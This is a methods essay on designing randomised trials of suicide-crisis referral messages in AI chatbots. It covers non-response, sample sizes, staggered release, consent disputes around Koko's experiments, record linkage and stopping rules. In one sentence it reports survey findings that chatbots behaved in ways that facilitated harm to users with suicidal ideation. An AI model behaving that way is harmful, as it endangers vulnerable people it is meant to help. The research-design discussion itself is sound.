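Many people will ignore the survey, as 59% did in the Koko trial. One remedy is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to reach them. Suppose 3,000 people get Version B and 40% answer the survey. Of the 1,800 who don't, the researchers choose 360 and contact them another way, with payment for their time. If 20% of the first responders and 10% of the chosen group had used a crisis service, the estimate for everyone would be:

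0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 10% = 14%

The estimate would have been 20% if it had included only the people who responded first. The method works fully only if nearly all of the 360 answer, so the researchers should also report how different those who don't answer would have to be to reverse the result.

Repeatedly contacting people in distress has its own risks. When Simon and colleagues planned their outreach trial, some of the people they consulted worried that repeated messages would be intrusive, while others worried that the outreach was too weak for people at such risk. After talking to people who had been suicidal, they settled on a maximum of three rounds, which would be a sensible limit for this study too. The study also needs clinicians on call, because some people will use the survey to say they are in danger.

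### Subgroups, languages and signs of harm

Zuromski and colleagues recommend examining whether chatbots' effects differ by age, race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and language. A single study can't test all of these reliably, so its researchers should name two or three comparisons in advance. One should be severity, because in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with suicidal ideation in the past year reported relying more on AI and encountering more AI behaviour that facilitated harm than people without it.

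The study should also account for language, since nearly all the existing research is in English. Translating the messages isn't enough, because a reassurance that crisis lines rarely send the police may not be true in every country, and a referral is of little use if nobody at the service speaks the user's language. The study should start in languages for which clinicians have checked the detector and a local service has checked the messages.

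The skills training that Simon and colleagues tested was followed by more self-harm, so the researchers should look for harm as carefully as for benefit. There are at least three kinds to look for:

- **Distress.** The next-day survey should ask whether the referral made the person feel better, worse or no different.
- **Concealment.** If people with Version B disclose less to the chatbot afterwards, they may be recovering or hiding their thoughts. A survey outside the app can help tell which. Fewer disclosures in chat, together with just as much suicidal ideation in the survey, would suggest concealment.
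- **Leaving the service.** The company should record who stops using the chatbot within 30 days and ask them why. Someone who left because they now talk to a friend has not been harmed, although the company has lost a user.

Existing chatbot studies offer little that a company could copy. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, found that their crisis protocols were inconsistent and that several had no way to identify a crisis. It points to the UK medicines regulator's standards for reporting adverse events, which would need adapting to conversations with an AI.

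### How many people the study needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n per group = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people expected to have the outcome with each version. The part in square brackets reflects random variation. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the study will detect the difference if it is real.

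If Version B raised the use of crisis services from 16% to 20%, roughly the difference in the Koko trial, the calculation would be:

7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1600) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440

The table adds assumed cases for attempts and deaths. The last column shows a case where only a tenth of users take up the feature and it does nothing for the rest.

| Outcome | Version A | Version B | People per group | People per group if a tenth take it up |
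|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a crisis service | 16% | 20% | 1,440 | 133,000 |
| Suicide attempt | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 3.8 million |
| Death by suicide | 20 per 100,000 | 16 per 100,000 | 1.76 million | 194 million |

If a tenth of users take it up, the average effect is a tenth as large, and service use would rise from 16% to 16.4%. Because the formula squares the difference, the required sample grows about a hundredfold (92 and 110 times in the table, because the random variation also changes slightly). Measuring the effect on deaths would require 388 million people across the two groups, more than the population of the United States.

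The required sample size also depends on how common the outcome is. When a feature reduces a rare outcome by a fifth, the formula simplifies to about 353/p₁. Among veterans flagged by REACH VET, 0.28% died by suicide within six months. At that rate, detecting a reduction of a fifth would take about 126,000 people per group instead of 1.76 million. This is a strong reason to study users the detector has flagged rather than everyone with an account.

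The 1,440 is a minimum for several reasons:

- **Recorded contacts.** Fewer people will reach a counsellor through a labelled link than say in a survey that they used a service. If the true figures were 4% and 5%, the study would need about 6,700 people per group.
- **Harm.** If 10% of people felt worse after Version A and 12% after Version B, detecting this would take about 3,800 survey answers per group. With a 40% response rate, that means 9,600 people.
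- **Subgroups.** Suppose the researchers want to know whether the effect differs between two equally large subgroups. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times the original sample, because each half yields a noisier estimate and the comparison combines the noise of both.
- **Extra versions.** Simon and colleagues compared two programmes with usual care, so they used a stricter significance level of 2.5% for each, and they aimed for 90% power. With those settings, 7.84 becomes about 12.4 and the 1,440 becomes about 2,280.

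A trial of Koko's size, with about 790 people per group, would have had only a 54% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 20%. A company as large as OpenAI could enrol 20,000 flagged users in less than a day, but it should spread enrolment over several weeks to avoid overloading the crisis service and to include weekends and at least one model update.

A study of this size could determine whether Version B gets more people to a counsellor, but not whether it prevents deaths, and the company should say so before the study starts.

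### Staggered release, invitations and monitoring

A simple randomised comparison isn't always possible. The company may want everyone to have a new feature soon, or users may have to switch it on themselves. The table gives the main alternatives.

| Design | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Everyone gets the feature, in random order | Users still waiting behave as they would have without the release, and effects appear before the last group gets the feature |
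| Encouragement design | The company invites a random half of users to switch on the feature | The invitation affects outcomes only by getting people to use the feature, and puts nobody off using it |
| Observational monitoring | The company compares users or periods without random assignment | After adjustment, nothing else that affects the outcome differs between them |

A company could use a **staggered release**, the design of the Washington primary care trial, and give the feature to another quarter of accounts every two weeks. Unlike the before-and-after analysis of Zero Suicide, this would compare people with and without the feature on the same dates. But the first group would have the feature for only six weeks before the last group got it, which is too short to measure most outcomes beyond contact with a service.

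Releasing the feature country by country would require a much larger sample than randomizing individuals, because people in the same country resemble one another. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per country and ρ measures how much they resemble one another. With 10,000 people per country and a ρ of only 0.001, the study would need about 11 times as many people. It would also need enough countries for random assignment to balance the differences between them.

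An **encouragement design** suits optional features such as Trusted Contact. Suppose that, among users whom the detector had flagged before, 15% of those invited enrol, compared with 5% of the others. Over the next year, 0.98% of the invited group and 1.00% of the others attempt suicide. Dividing the difference in attempts by the difference in enrolment gives the effect on people who enrolled because of the invitation:

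(1.00 − 0.98) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.2 percentage points

This calculation fails if the invitation works in some other way, for example by prompting people to call a friend without enrolling. Comparing invited and uninvited users would still be valid, but it would measure the effect of the invitation. Simon and colleagues used this comparison for their randomised offer. An encouragement design is also fully subject to dilution, so detecting the difference in this example would take about 3.8 million people per group.

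**Observational monitoring** is the easiest method to arrange, but it provides the weakest evidence of benefit. Slingshot's audit of Ash, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), recommends auditing real conversations as a complement to testing before release. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes the use of human oversight of risk detection and escalation in a mental health chatbot. Monitoring can reveal missed cases and slow responses. To estimate a feature's effect from it, a company would have to assume that people who use the feature are otherwise like those who don't, and the outreach trial showed how misleading that assumption can be. Monitoring is most useful after a trial, to check that the feature still works when the model changes.

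### Consent and the Koko disputes

In October 2022, Koko let users draft supportive messages to one another with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The person writing could edit, send or reject each draft. The test involved about 4,000 people and produced some 30,000 messages. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Robert Morris wrote on Twitter that people had rated these messages more highly than those written by humans alone, but that the approach failed once people learned a machine had helped write them. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people seeking help.

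In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, and that Koko had explained the AI's role when users joined and had labelled each message as written with a bot. He later told CrisisTalk that both the writers and the recipients had opted in. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that the medical ethicist Art Caplan criticized the test as exactly the way to set back the use of AI in mental health. According to Gizmodo, the test neither needed nor received approval from an ethics board.

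A second Koko experiment, the social media trial by Cohen and colleagues, is the better precedent for a test of referrals. According to a Motherboard article reproduced on downes.ca, Koko's bot asked young people who had used crisis-related words what they were struggling with. It then randomly gave those at risk either a hotline number or a one-minute exercise that ended with a safety plan and crisis contacts. Among 374 participants, those who got the exercise felt less hopeless ten minutes later and were more than twice as likely to report using the resources.

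The participants had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, and had done so when they might have been suicidal. Stony Brook University's ethics board had decided the work did not involve human subjects, because its researchers only analysed anonymous data that Koko had collected. Caplan called the trial "completely, horribly unethical". Morris replied that asking for consent at that moment would "churn out a ton of people" and block their access to help.

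Making a suicidal person complete a consent form before seeing a crisis number could do harm, but hardly anyone reads terms of service, so accepting them is poor evidence of consent. A company can avoid much of this conflict by telling all users in plain language, before any crisis, that it compares different versions of its safety messages, and letting them opt out with one tap. It could ask at the same time for separate permission to send surveys and to link their accounts to health records.

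An independent ethics board would still have to waive individual consent for the randomisation. Simon and colleagues got their waiver with an argument about added risk, which also applies when both referrals being compared give crisis contacts. The argument is weaker for a chatbot company than for a health system, because the company's users didn't come to it for medical care and it has a commercial interest in the result. The board should therefore be free to require changes, and the company should publish the board's decision.

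### Linking accounts to health and death records

Only outside records can show whether people later went to hospital after a suicide attempt or died. Morrin proposes that people donate their chat transcripts with consent, and that researchers link these to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The proposal calls for keeping identifying details separate and analysing the data in a secure environment. A company could do this in four steps:

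1. It sends an independent linkage centre the names and birth dates of users who gave permission, each with a study number.
2. The centre finds their hospital and death records and sends the outcomes to a secure research environment, under the study number alone.
3. The company sends the same environment each person's study number and referral version, but no conversations.
4. Researchers compare the groups and release only totals.

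The company then never learns what happened to a particular user, and the researchers never learn anyone's name. If the list contained only flagged users, the linkage centre would know that everyone on it might be suicidal, so the company should include everyone who gave permission, flagged or not. Removing names from individual records doesn't fully protect users. Motherboard cites a 2019 study which found that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans.

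The company has to ask people's permission to link their records before randomising them, because a version that annoys people might make them less willing to agree. Linkage can also miss suicide attempts, and if it finds only 80% of them in each group, the number of people needed to detect a fall in the attempt rate from 1% to 0.8% rises from 35,000 to about 44,000 per group. If one user in ten has given permission, the company would have to enrol nearly 440,000 people per group. Several companies might need to pool their results, which would come late because records of suicide attempts can take three months or more to appear.

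### Oversight and stopping rules

An independent monitoring board, but not the company, should see the results for each version while the study is running. In the outreach trial, the study statistician reported to such a board, and the rest of the staff didn't see the comparisons.

The board can only tell whether the referral increases the risk of suicide attempts by comparing attempt rates between groups, not by investigating each attempt. In a study with 35,000 people per group and an attempt rate of 1%, it should expect about 350 attempts in each group even if the referral does no harm. Simon and colleagues made the same argument about their own trial.

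Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the board tests for a difference at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The board should therefore set the review dates and thresholds in advance. A reasonable rule would be to pause Version B if distress or suicidal ideation is significantly higher at the 1% level in any review, and to pause it at once for an obvious fault, such as a wrong phone number. The board should also be able to stop the study if the crisis service can't cope.

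Simon and colleagues planned no early checks for benefit, partly because most patients would have joined before enough outcomes were available. A chatbot company has more reason to check early because it could give everyone a better referral within days. The threshold for benefit should be much stricter than the one for harm, perhaps 0.1%, because early results often exaggerate a benefit.

### Publishing the result, and objections to the whole idea

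The company should register the design, main outcome and analysis before enrolling anyone, and commit to a publication date whatever the result. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished. A null result can be useful if the report gives its margin of error. With 1,440 people per group and 16% using a service in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. Another company could then rule out a four-point gain from Version B and try something else.

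Legal risk gives companies a reason to keep such results private, or not to look for them. Saltz and Leibowicz found that legal sensitivity and competition already limit what AI companies share about suicide prevention. Miers and Yeh argue in an opinion piece, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, that holding companies liable could backfire by escalating users' distress and discouraging them from disclosing it. Whether or not they are right about the law, the proposed study could show whether a cautious referral causes these harms, because it measures both.

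Another objection is that a company shouldn't evaluate itself. Zuromski and colleagues note that chatbot companies can currently develop both their products and the measures used to judge them. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for independent trials of public chatbots before release, an independent fund that companies could contribute to, and a public register of adverse events. Outside control of the analysis would make the result more credible. But a trial completed before release can't measure effects in ordinary use, and outsiders depend on the company for much of the data. As a practical compromise, the company could run the two versions while an independent group holds the data, analyzes it and has the right to publish its analysis.

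The hardest objection to answer is that chatbots change faster than researchers can study them. By the time hospital records arrive, the company may have replaced the model several times. This is another reason to test a fixed message that the app inserts, which can stay the same when the model changes. With the ethics board's approval, the company could also keep assigning a small share of flagged users to the older version after the study ends. It could then check after each new release whether the difference in contacts with counsellors persists.
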